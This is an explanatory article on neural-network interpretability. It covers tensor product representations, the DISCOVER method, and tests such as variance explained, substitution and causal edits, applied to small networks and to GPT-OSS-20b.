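# Explaining neural networks with explicitly interpretable representations: how far the method reaches and where it fails to scale

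## What is an explicitly interpretable representation, and how is it tested?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or the name of an animal. It does this through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the details of that arithmetic by adjusting millions or billions of values until the outputs come out right. Engineers therefore have networks that translate and write code, but they don't know how the networks do it. The research field called interpretability tries to explain this.

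One way to explain a neural network is to describe, in terms a person understands, what it has recorded about an input partway through its computation, and then test whether that description can replace the network's own numbers. Such a description is an explicitly interpretable representation if every part of it has a stated meaning and a computer can calculate a vector (a list of numbers) from it to compare with the network's.

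### Activations

The network's own vectors are its activations, and it computes one at each layer for each piece of the input. In a large language model (LLM), a network that learns to predict text, the pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Dogs jump." has three tokens, so the model typically computes three vectors for it at every layer. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines seven LLMs whose vectors contain from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers each.

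McCoy and colleagues print a short example of a vector beside the syntax tree of the sentence it represents. The vector begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, and nothing in it looks like a subject or a verb. There are two reasons why a single number in such a vector often doesn't track a single property, such as whether the text is in French.

Suppose a network stores two-letter strings as two numbers, with A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3. The string CA is then [3, 1], which anyone can read. If the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, CA becomes roughly [1.41, 2.83], and each number depends on both letters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a rotation loses no information, since rotating back restores the original. Later layers can undo it with ordinary arithmetic, so training does little to favor the readable version. Individual numbers can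 also be hard to read because a network can record more properties than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition, and the properties then have to share numbers. In both cases the meaning lies in directions in the space of vectors, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers, so a reader who inspects the numbers one at a time will miss it.

### Activations as sums of concepts

Most work on activations starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present in the input. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it in two dimensions. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the activation for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The more general form allows for degrees. Write h(x) for the activation on input x, ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on for the values of named properties ("is written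 in French", "mentions a dog"), and w₁, w₂ and so on for the directions that go with them. Then

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ.

Much of the idea's appeal comes from a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that this finding held up unevenly. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early benchmark but under 30% on a larger one.

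The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, has clear counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models of the current type, but grants that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. This weaker version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues complain that evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

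Adding one direction per word also ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum whichever directions are chosen. A network that tells the two apart must record more than which words are present.

### Naming first or naming afterwards

In the plainest sense, a feature is one property of the input that a representation records, and a concept is a feature that people have a name for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other things that researchers call features, including directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit.

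Many researchers find directions first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its training does not reward directions for being understandable to people. A person or a language model then names each direction by describing what the inputs that activate it most have in common.

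To build an explicitly interpretable representation, the researcher chooses the meanings first and then fits vectors to them, rather than finding directions first and labelling them afterwards. This removes the labelling step, which is a weak point of the other approach. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can score well because it names something merely correlated with what the direction does, and then fail on new data. The drawback is that the researcher has to know which meanings to include. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise the standard objection to fixed sets of concepts, that the network may have learned something that is not on the list.

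### Three kinds of explicit representation

A filler-role description lists the elements of a structure (the fillers) and the position each one occupies (its role). The fraction 3/7 has the filler 3 in the role of numerator and the filler 7 in the role of denominator; "cats chase dogs" has "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb and "dogs" as object. The researcher chooses a rule, called a role scheme, that assigns the roles. Multiplying each filler's vector by its role's vector and adding the results gives a single vector, called a tensor product representation (TPR). Since "cats" times "subject" differs from "cats" times "object", the sum depends on who chases whom. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to fit TPRs to networks.

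**Lists of named properties.** The description gives a value for each property on a fixed list written by a person, such as sentiment, topic, or whether the text mentions a dog. Each property also has a direction, so the vector is the weighted sum in the formula above. Some researchers build the list into the network as a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces every prediction to pass through scores for named concepts.

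**Free prose.** The description is a passage of ordinary text, which a trained model turns into a vector. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model writes the passage from an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from the passage. Prose doesn't quite fit the distinction between naming first and naming afterwards, because English words have their meanings before anyone looks at the network, but the first language model, not a researcher, chooses which words to write.

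### Measuring the fit

The simplest test asks how close the calculated vector comes to the real one. Let h be an activation, ĥ the vector calculated from the description, and h̄ the average activation over the whole set of inputs. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the squared distance. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. An FVE of 0 means that the description does no better than ignoring the input and guessing the average every time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report values of 0.6 to 0.8 by this formula. Comparing such figures across papers takes some care, because, as an online post titled *PSA* warns, some researchers divide total error by total variance while others work out a ratio for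 each sample and average the ratios.

A high FVE shows that the description contains enough information to locate the activation, but not that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld make this point about prose, but it applies more widely. A passport number, for example, identifies one person exactly without describing them. A high FVE also does not show that the description captures the part of the activation that matters to the network.

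### Putting the description in the network's place

The substitution test addresses that last gap. The researcher replaces the network's activations with the calculated vectors, runs the rest of the network, and counts how often the output is still correct.

An invented example shows how far this can diverge from FVE. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is always 10 or −10, the second is always 0.1 or −0.1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The output depends only on the sign of the second number. The average activation is [0, 0], and the average squared distance from it is 10² + 0.1² = 100.01.

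An explanation that captures only the first number predicts [10, 0] or [−10, 0]. Its squared error is 0.01, so its FVE is 1 − 0.01/100.01, or 0.9999. If we put its vectors into the network, the second number is always 0, so the network gives the same output on every input and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation that captures only the second number has a squared error of 100 and an FVE of 0.0001, but the network is always right when given its vectors.

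| Explanation captures | FVE | Correct outputs after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | 0.9999 | 50% |
| Second number only | 0.0001 | 100% |

The gap also appears in real networks, though it is less extreme. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted TPRs to small networks that copy or reverse sequences of digits. The fit left about 6% of the variance unexplained (R² = 0.9385, a measure similar to FVE). The networks still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time, so the unexplained 6% contributed little to their accuracy.

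Shi and colleagues describe a case closer to the invented one, in which Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's vectors for various concepts into two parts. One was a small component built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and the other was the remainder. The small component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching component of a second concept brought that concept into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Shi and colleagues found no replication of this experiment, and the exact size of the small component depends on a somewhat arbitrary setting, so the percentages deserve less weight than the finding that swapping the small component had the larger effect.

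Passing the substitution test shows that the description contains what the rest of the network needs for the inputs and task tested, but it may contain more than that. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a network that records each letter's position counting from the left. A description that counts from both ends would pass perfectly, because fitting it can leave the extra information unused, but this wouldn't show that the network also counts from the right. A lookup table with a separate vector for every possible input would score 100% too, and it would explain nothing. The test is informative only when the description is too constrained to fit just anything. It also helps to test a deliberately deficient description for comparison, such as one that records which words occur but not where.

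### Editing one part

A causal intervention changes one part of the activation, rather than replacing all of it as substitution does, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld use an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the edit would very likely have led to a different answer or no change.

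Passing this test shows that the network's behaviour depends on the part in question in the way claimed. The size of the edit needed to change the output can't be judged from variance. In the invented case, adding 0.2 to the second number can reverse the output, while adding 20 to the first does nothing. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a small trained network. Features that were harder to compute took up less of the variance than an easy one, and much smaller edits were enough to flip them.

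A successful edit can still leave it unclear what the edited part is. Šekrst and Geld observe that if changing a state changes a model's choices, the state might be a belief, a record of the instructions, or just a leaning towards one output, because editing any of these would have the same effect.

### Unseen combinations

The remaining test applies to descriptions with parts that combine, and checks whether the description is just a lookup table. A filler-role description might pass the earlier tests by memorising one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withhold certain filler-role pairings when fitting the description, but not when training the network, and then test the description on inputs that contain them.

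They calculate the best accuracy memorisation could achieve. Suppose the network copies the list A M C D Q W, and the fitting data never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. A memorised description can place M, Q and W, but it must guess how to arrange the other three letters in the remaining slots. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, and only one is correct. For n unseen pairings of letter and slot, the maximum accuracy is therefore 1/n!. With one unseen pairing this equals 1, because only one letter and one slot are left, so the test cannot distinguish memorisation from anything better. The test becomes informative at two unseen pairings, where the maximum is 1/2, and at four the maximum is 1/24.

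A score clearly above the ceiling shows that the network's vectors for pairings follow a regular pattern, because otherwise the vectors seen during fitting could not be used to predict the vector for an unseen pairing. This result applies only to how the network encodes inputs it already handles, so the network may still perform poorly on combinations missing from its own training.

### What a representation contains and how the network computes it

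All four tests concern what a vector contains and how its contents are arranged. Within this scope, Zhang and McCoy distinguish which concepts the network encodes from the structure it uses to encode them. They choose simple inputs with a fixed format so that there is little doubt about which concepts are encoded and the experiment can isolate the structure.

McCoy and colleagues leave to future work how networks produce these vectors, how later layers process them, and how their structure arises in training. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a finished feather but not how feathers grow. A TPR can closely match a network's activations even if the network never multiplies a filler by a role, and most networks have no component that performs that multiplication. On Shi and colleagues' six-level scale for grading claims about features, successful substitution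 is at the fourth level and successful intervention at the fifth. The top level requires an account that correctly predicts the network's internal activity and output under changes that weren't used to build the account.

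## Can words and their positions replace a network's own vectors?

### The binding problem

A sum of word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and they encountered it decades before language models existed, when they asked how a brain joins separate pieces of information, such as a feature and a position. It arises wherever arrangement matters, as in subtraction (4 − 7 is not 7 − 4) and conditionals ("if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P"). McCoy and colleagues also cite Lewis Carroll's example that "I breathe when I sleep" means something different from "I sleep when I breathe".

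A crude fix is to give each word a separate vector for every position it can occupy. "Cats as subject" and "cats as object" then become unrelated concepts, and the two sentences get different sums. But this requires a vector for every combination of word and position. With 50,000 words and 1,000 positions, that is 50 million vectors, compared with 51,000 if each word and each position had its own vector. Zhang and McCoy call the number for natural language "hopelessly large". The fix also loses whatever the two uses of "cats" have in common.

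### Multiplying words by positions

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a way to build the code for "cats as subject" from a vector for "cats" and a vector for "subject". He described these tensor product representations (TPRs) briefly in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) and at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). In the version that McCoy and colleagues use, the vector for a whole structure is

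W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b.

Each f is the vector for a filler, such as a word, and the r beside it is the vector for that filler's role. The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and puts the results in a grid (a matrix). W and b then turn the sum of these matrices into a vector of the length the network uses.

A small example shows why this keeps the two sentences apart. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because both sentences share it. The first and second rows of each matrix then represent cats and dogs, respectively, and the first and second columns represent subject and object.

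```
"cats chase dogs"

cats ⊗ subject   dogs ⊗ object     total
    1  0             0  0           1  0
    0  0      +      0  1     =     0  1

"dogs chase cats"

dogs ⊗ subject   cats ⊗ object     total
    0  0             0  1           0  1
    1  0      +      0  0     =     1  0
```

Simple addition would have given (1, 1) both times.

We can also read the sentence back from the matrix. To find out who is chasing, we multiply the matrix by the subject vector (1, 0), so each row gives its first entry times 1 plus its second entry times 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for cats, for "cats chase dogs" and (0, 1), the vector for dogs, for "dogs chase cats". Researchers call this operation unbinding.

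Unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a mixture of the others, but the vector to multiply by may differ from the role vector. Suppose the subject vector is (1, 0) and the object vector is (1, 1). The matrix for "cats chase dogs" then has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) recovers cats, because (1, −1) gives 1 when multiplied with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector.

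W and b are there for practical reasons. A filler vector with m numbers and a role vector with n numbers produce a matrix of m × n numbers, which rarely matches the length of a network's vectors, so W converts between the two lengths. Without W, matching a network whose vectors have 127 numbers would require either the fillers or the roles to have only one number each, because 127 is prime. W also accounts for rotations and stretches, like the rotation that turned the readable code [3, 1] for CA into roughly [1.41, 2.83], so a network does not fail the test just because its axes point in other directions.

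Since W acts on each matrix separately, a TPR is still a sum with one vector per filler-role pair, and so it's a special case of the linear representation hypothesis with a rule added for building the vectors from parts. Even the bare sum ties different inputs to one another. If v(Q M Z) is the vector for the list Q M Z, and roles count from the left, then

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z),

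because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this equation. Zhang and McCoy checked relations of this kind in the networks themselves, without fitting anything. In small networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers, they computed sums such as v(2 1 7) − v(3 1 0) + v(3 5 0), and then looked for the nearest vector among those of all the lists in the evaluation. The nearest one was the predicted list, here 2 5 7, in 99.2% of cases.

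### How DISCOVER tests for a TPR

Smolensky proposed TPRs as a way to design networks. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) asked whether ordinary networks learn them through training alone, and introduced the fitting method now called DISCOVER. For example, a network might be trained to reverse lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, compresses Q M Z into one vector, and its second half, the decoder, has to write Z M Q from that vector. The test has four steps.

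1. The researcher chooses the fillers, here the letters, and a role scheme.
2. A computer looks for the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the TPR as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors. It minimises the average squared difference and leaves the network itself unchanged.
3. The researcher disconnects the encoder and gives the decoder the TPR for each test list. The decoder gets no extra training to help it cope.
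4. The score is the share of test lists for which the decoder writes the entire output correctly.

In the 2026 letter experiments, each filler vector and each role vector had 20 numbers. Their product had 400 numbers, which W reduced to the 64 that the networks used.

As the invented two-number network showed, a fit can achieve a low squared error by capturing whatever varies most, whether or not the network relies on it. LLM activations often contain a few numbers that vary hugely but have little effect on behaviour. McCoy and colleagues therefore rescaled every number in the LLM activations to the same spread before fitting. They reversed the rescaling before putting TPRs back into an LLM.

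Researchers express their hypothesis through the role scheme they choose. For letter lists, McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles (lists of up to six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right to left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last | 6 |
| Two-way | 1st, and 4th from end | 2nd, and 3rd from end | 3rd, and 2nd from end | 4th, and last | 21 |
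| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

The bag of words is the deliberately deficient description, since it records which letters occur but not where. The neighbour scheme, known in psychology as Wickelroles, was used there and in an influential early network that learned English past tenses.

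### Lists of letters

The 2026 experiments cover four network designs. A multi-layer perceptron takes in the whole list at once. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes one letter at a time, updating a single vector. A Transformer, the design behind most LLMs, has one vector per letter, and each vector can use information from the others. A standard Transformer is a rather easy case because each vector may only need to hold its own letter. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a fourth design, the bottleneck Transformer, whose decoder has access to only the vector at the first letter, so that vector has to hold all the information about the list.

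They trained each design to copy lists of one to six letters, to reverse them, and to interleave them by taking letters alternately from the two ends (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). They trained ten networks for each design and task and tried five role schemes on each network, for a total of 600 fits.

Two-way positions succeeded in all twelve pairings of design and task. The average score was 0.973 for bottleneck Transformers that reverse lists and above 0.99 for each of the other eleven pairings. The bag of words failed in every pairing. This was inevitable because the networks do their tasks almost perfectly and all three tasks depend on order, but it confirms that the decoder can't reconstruct the order from another source.

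The two-way scheme contains both one-way schemes, so it can never do worse than either, and its success alone leaves open which direction a network counts in. The one-way schemes are more telling. Left-to-right roles generally did better on copying and right-to-left roles on reversing, while on interleaving neither did well in most designs. The 2018 paper had found the same pattern in GRUs that processed lists of digits, and it gives exact scores, averaged over five networks:

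| Task | Left to right | Right to left | Two-way | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The last row serves as a control because sorting is the only task that can be done without knowing the order of the input. It's also the only task where the bag of words nearly matches the best scheme. The 2026 experiments repeated this with letters and all four designs, and the bag of words again gave a reasonable approximation. It still tended to do worse than the two-way scheme, so most of the sorting networks seem to keep some information about the input order even though they don't need it. The fits were also looser here, with the best of six schemes reaching only 0.871 for the standard Transformer.

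Two-way roles provide more adjustable numbers than one-way roles, but the scores don't support this as the reason they do better. There are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 two-way roles, yet neighbour roles scored lower in every pairing. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles are equal in number, but on reversal one scored 0.06 and the other 0.99. Neighbour roles are at a disadvantage because they can't distinguish A A B A A A from A A A B A A, but such lists are too rare among random ones to explain the gap.

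The method doesn't fit every network either. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues also trained GRUs that read and wrote the list in both directions at once. These networks got only 83% of lists right, and none of the six role schemes tried approximated them well. They may have used an untested role scheme, a different kind of code, or no consistent code at all. Even a good fit leaves some uncertainty, though less, about which code a network uses. Several rival formalisms, such as holographic reduced representations, also bind fillers to roles and add up the results. Each is equivalent to a TPR with a suitable W, so DISCOVER would succeed on a network that used any of them.

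### Full stops in seven language models

In 2018, the method worked much less well on real sentences than on artificial lists of letters. McCoy and colleagues applied it to four sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector for use in other tasks. They trained classifiers on the original vectors, then substituted the TPRs and counted how often the classifiers gave the same answer. Adding positions to the bag of words made no marked difference for judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, but it helped more in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For an encoder called SPINN, roles based on a parse tree preserved 76% of the answers, compared with 58% for the bag of words. For another, Skip-thought, no scheme preserved more than 37%. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the encoders' training tasks, like the sorting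 task, had made little use of word order.

The 2026 paper returns to sentences, using seven LLMs: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. An LLM produces a vector for each token at each layer rather than one for the whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the closing full stop. In these models a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the full stop's vector is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence.

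They first had to establish that the full stop's vector captures the text before it. For each model, they trained a separate small Transformer, or reader, at each of five layers from first to last to reproduce that text from the vector. An output counted as correct only if every word was right and in order. The readers were perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They were typically right more than 85% of the time on lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% on complex sentences, such as those with subordinate clauses or passives. They then fitted TPRs to the full stops' vectors and gave the TPRs to the readers.

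- **Lists.** Two-way positions did about as well as the LLMs' own vectors. Roles that name the preceding word did substantially worse, although there were 301 of them against 12 two-way roles. The lists contained no repeated words, so in this case the losing scheme did hold enough information to reconstruct every list.
- **Simple sentences.** The three roles of subject, verb and object gave a perfect score.
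- **Complex sentences.** Two-way positions gave a strong approximation, and the reader did even better with it than with the LLMs' own vectors. Roles taken from each word's place in the parse tree did clearly worse.

The result for complex sentences is surprising because earlier research had found plenty of syntax in LLMs. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the reader's task, repeating the words in order, had favoured a code based on order. They trained new readers to write out a parse tree instead, and two-way positions still did best. The full stop's vector seems to encode the sentence mainly as a sequence, from which a reader can work out the syntax.

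The perfect score on simple sentences shows that a sum of three vectors out of 176 retains everything the reader needs to tell 102,400 sentences apart. McCoy and colleagues made those sentences from 80 nouns and 16 verbs (80 × 16 × 80), which give only 176 filler-role pairs. The fit could have memorised a separate vector for each pair, so the score does not show that the models build "poet as object" from a vector for "poet" and one for "object". Tests on unseen combinations address that question.

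The sum also leaves out much else. Zhang and McCoy ran a similar fit on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and report only that R², the share of variance explained, was above 0.60 for all three LLMs they tried. It was above 0.90 for embedding models, which are trained to represent whole sentences. Only three words vary in these sentences. So, unless the fit fell short of the best possible sum, the unexplained variance in the LLMs reflects combinations of words, perhaps how plausible it is for one person to do that to the other. A TPR with one term per word cannot represent such information.

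The full-stop experiments have a larger gap. The system that kept working after the substitution was the reader the researchers had trained for the purpose, not the LLM. The LLM might store a sentence in this form at the full stop without using it.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To close that gap, McCoy and colleagues put TPRs into an LLM and let it complete the task from there. Because of the computation required, they tested only one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. They gave it six tasks from arithmetic, logic, code and language. The last two columns below give the number of roles in two of the five schemes they compared, one based on positions in the string and the other on functions in the task.

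| Task | Simplified example | Answer | Two-way roles | Task-specific roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Code execution | change(y), where "change" puts Q at the front of a list and y is S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 993 | 1,130 |
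| Present tense | The spies helped the poet. | The spies help the poet. | 993 | 1,130 |
| Question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? | 1,038 | 1,283 |

The actual problems were longer. Each syllogism came with four candidate conclusions, each code problem defined two functions and two lists, and the sentences in the language tasks could contain relative clauses and prepositional phrases. GPT-OSS correctly answered 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% of the problems in every other task.

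The substitution went much further than before. Each prompt began with instructions and at least one solved example, which stayed the same throughout a task, and McCoy and colleagues left the vectors for these unchanged. From the start of the actual problem onwards, they replaced every token's vector at all 25 layers. They fitted a separate TPR model for each layer but assumed the same fillers and roles at every layer. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the replacements.

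When each token has its own vector, the researcher has to decide what that vector is supposed to contain, and the five role schemes differ on this. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the two "self" schemes assume that the vector for "helped" describes only that word and either its position in the string or its function in the task (here, main verb). The two "all" schemes assume that the vector also describes "The" and "spy", each with its own role. The fifth scheme treats the vector as a bag of words containing "The", "spy" and "helped".

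In the task-specific "all" scheme, a role combines the function of the earlier token with that of the current one. The word "spy" has the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb" within the vector for "helped", and "subject noun, as seen from the object noun" within the vector for "poet". McCoy and colleagues chose these roles because a word's effect on another should depend on how the two are related. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the word "tall" should affect the vector for "poet" more than the vector for "spy".

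This scheme gave the best result on all six tasks, and its scores were very close to the untouched model's. The largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its advantage over the corresponding "self" scheme suggests that a token's vector in GPT-OSS carries information about the preceding text as well as the token itself.

The advantage over plain positions makes sense because the parts can vary in length. In the code problems, the lists x and y each hold one to three letters, so when y comes after x, the distance of its second letter from the start of the prompt depends on the length of x. A scheme that counts tokens gives that letter different roles as x changes length, and gives the same role to letters with different functions. The task-specific scheme records it as "second letter of y, the second list defined", however long x is. In arithmetic, the roles record which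 operators have appeared so far, because the order of operations determines what a number combines with.

The objection about the number of roles applies here too, because task-specific roles outnumber two-way roles in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, syllogisms, the task-specific scheme won with fewer roles. In code execution, the task-specific "self" scheme, with 99 roles, scored slightly higher than the two-way "all" scheme, with 1,329. The case for task-specific roles is weaker in the three language tasks, where two-way positions came close to the winning scheme with fewer roles. We can't tell from the scores alone whether GPT-OSS tracks syntax or word order in these tasks, so McCoy and colleagues rely on interventions for that.

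The small gaps in score don't establish that GPT-OSS gives the same answers after the substitution, because the score only counts correct answers. The original model gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, and it could get a similar number wrong after the substitution but miss different ones. The substitution also stops where the model's reply begins. From there on, GPT-OSS computes its own vectors, drawing on the replaced ones. The TPR for 7 + −6 × 3 has terms for the individual digits and signs but none for the product of −6 and 3, so GPT-OSS presumably multiplies them itself, after the substitution. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit description can replace the model's encoding of the problem, but it doesn't show how the model solves it.

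The four domains also have a lot in common. GPT-OSS receives arithmetic, logic, code and English sentences all as short strings of tokens, so someone who knows the task can take the fillers directly from the text and write a parser to supply the roles. There are only 13,718 arithmetic problems, each with three numbers from −9 to 9, and templates or small grammars generated the rest of the material. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple program could perform each of these tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most things people do with language.

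## Does the network use the structure that was written down for it?

GPT-OSS can carry out its six tasks when explicit vectors replace its own. But that test replaces the whole representation at once, so it doesn't show that each part has the effect its name implies. A TPR is a sum with one term for each filler-role pair, so a researcher can test a part by changing only its term. For example, changing the term for "spy as subject" should change who does the helping.

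### Swapping one term for another

Suppose a network stores the list Q M Z as a TPR with left-to-right roles. Write h(Q M Z) for its activation and t(Z, 3rd) for the fitted term that stands for Z in third place. Then

h(Q M Z) − t(Z, 3rd) + t(U, 3rd) ≈ h(Q M U).

To test this, McCoy and colleagues take the network's real activation, subtract one term, add the other and let the network continue. A network that reverses lists should then write U M Q. The edit can change every number in the vector, but it leaves unchanged whatever part of the activation the TPR failed to capture.

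Nearly all such edits worked in the small letter-list networks. McCoy and colleagues left out the standard Transformer because each of its vectors describes a single letter, so the edit would overwrite the whole vector. Edits to the full stops in seven LLMs worked almost as well, although the output there again came from a separately trained reader, not the LLM.

GPT-OSS itself is harder to edit. In the role scheme that fitted it best, each token's vector also describes the tokens before it. To turn "The spy helped the poet" into "The astronaut helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues have to change the vectors for "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, at every layer. In the vector for "helped", they subtract "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb" and add "astronaut" in the same role. They make the same swap in the other vectors, using each vector's own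 version of the role.

They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each kind. On average, GPT-OSS gave the answer that fits the edited input 90.3% of the time. One kind changes a filler in an arithmetic problem. The model receives −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, and the edit turns the 3 into an 8, so the answer should become −34. Another kind changes a role. The model has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and the edit moves "polite" from the object to the subject, so the model should write "The polite economists stop the tourists".

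| Edit | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | Filler | 0.978 |
| Replace a letter in a list in computer code | Filler | 0.99 |
| Replace the function that the code calls | Filler | 0.95 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | Role | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Role | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Role | 0.980 |
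| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Role | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Role | 0.892 |

The relative clauses are the most impressive case. In the example McCoy and colleagues print, the verb inside the clause must change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun, so GPT-OSS had to infer a consequence of the new structure. Most of these examples score well above 0.903, so other kinds of edit did worse. Some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes by the model, since it gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong without any editing.

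McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the token itself and leaving its traces in later tokens unchanged. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at the word itself, while information about how the words fit together is spread over many tokens. Someone who edited one token and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that GPT-OSS doesn't represent the role.

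In the language tasks, plain positions had fitted the activations nearly as well as syntactic roles, so an edit that seems to move an adjective from subject to object might only be moving it from one numbered position to another. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
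- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but each worked on practically every example of its own sentence type and on practically none of the other. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, either edit should have worked on either type. Across eight such comparisons, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 worked at most 7% of the time. The other four, which all involve relative clauses, worked between 38% and 61% of the time, so word order probably has some influence there.

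### Pairings missing from the fit

The edits would also succeed if GPT-OSS had an unrelated vector for every pairing of filler and role, because the researcher would subtract one memorised vector and add another.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two networks whose structure they know in advance. The first network's encoder is a TPR by construction. The second network's encoder has a random vector for every pairing of letter and position, and adds up the vectors for the pairings in the list. They froze both encoders and trained a decoder for each, and both networks then copied lists correctly more than 99% of the time. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well when the data used to fit it included all the pairings. When that data lacked some of the pairings in the test lists, DISCOVER still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

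This is why the test on unseen combinations matters so much. A memorised description that faces n unseen pairings can score at most 1/n!. For the letter lists, McCoy and colleagues withheld A from first place, B from second and so on, counting from both ends. With larger numbers of unseen pairings, the average score was well above this ceiling for eleven of the twelve combinations of network design and task, though scores for some varied a lot between runs. The descriptions of the full stops in all seven LLMs also passed, apart from the first layer in some cases, and so did those for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks.

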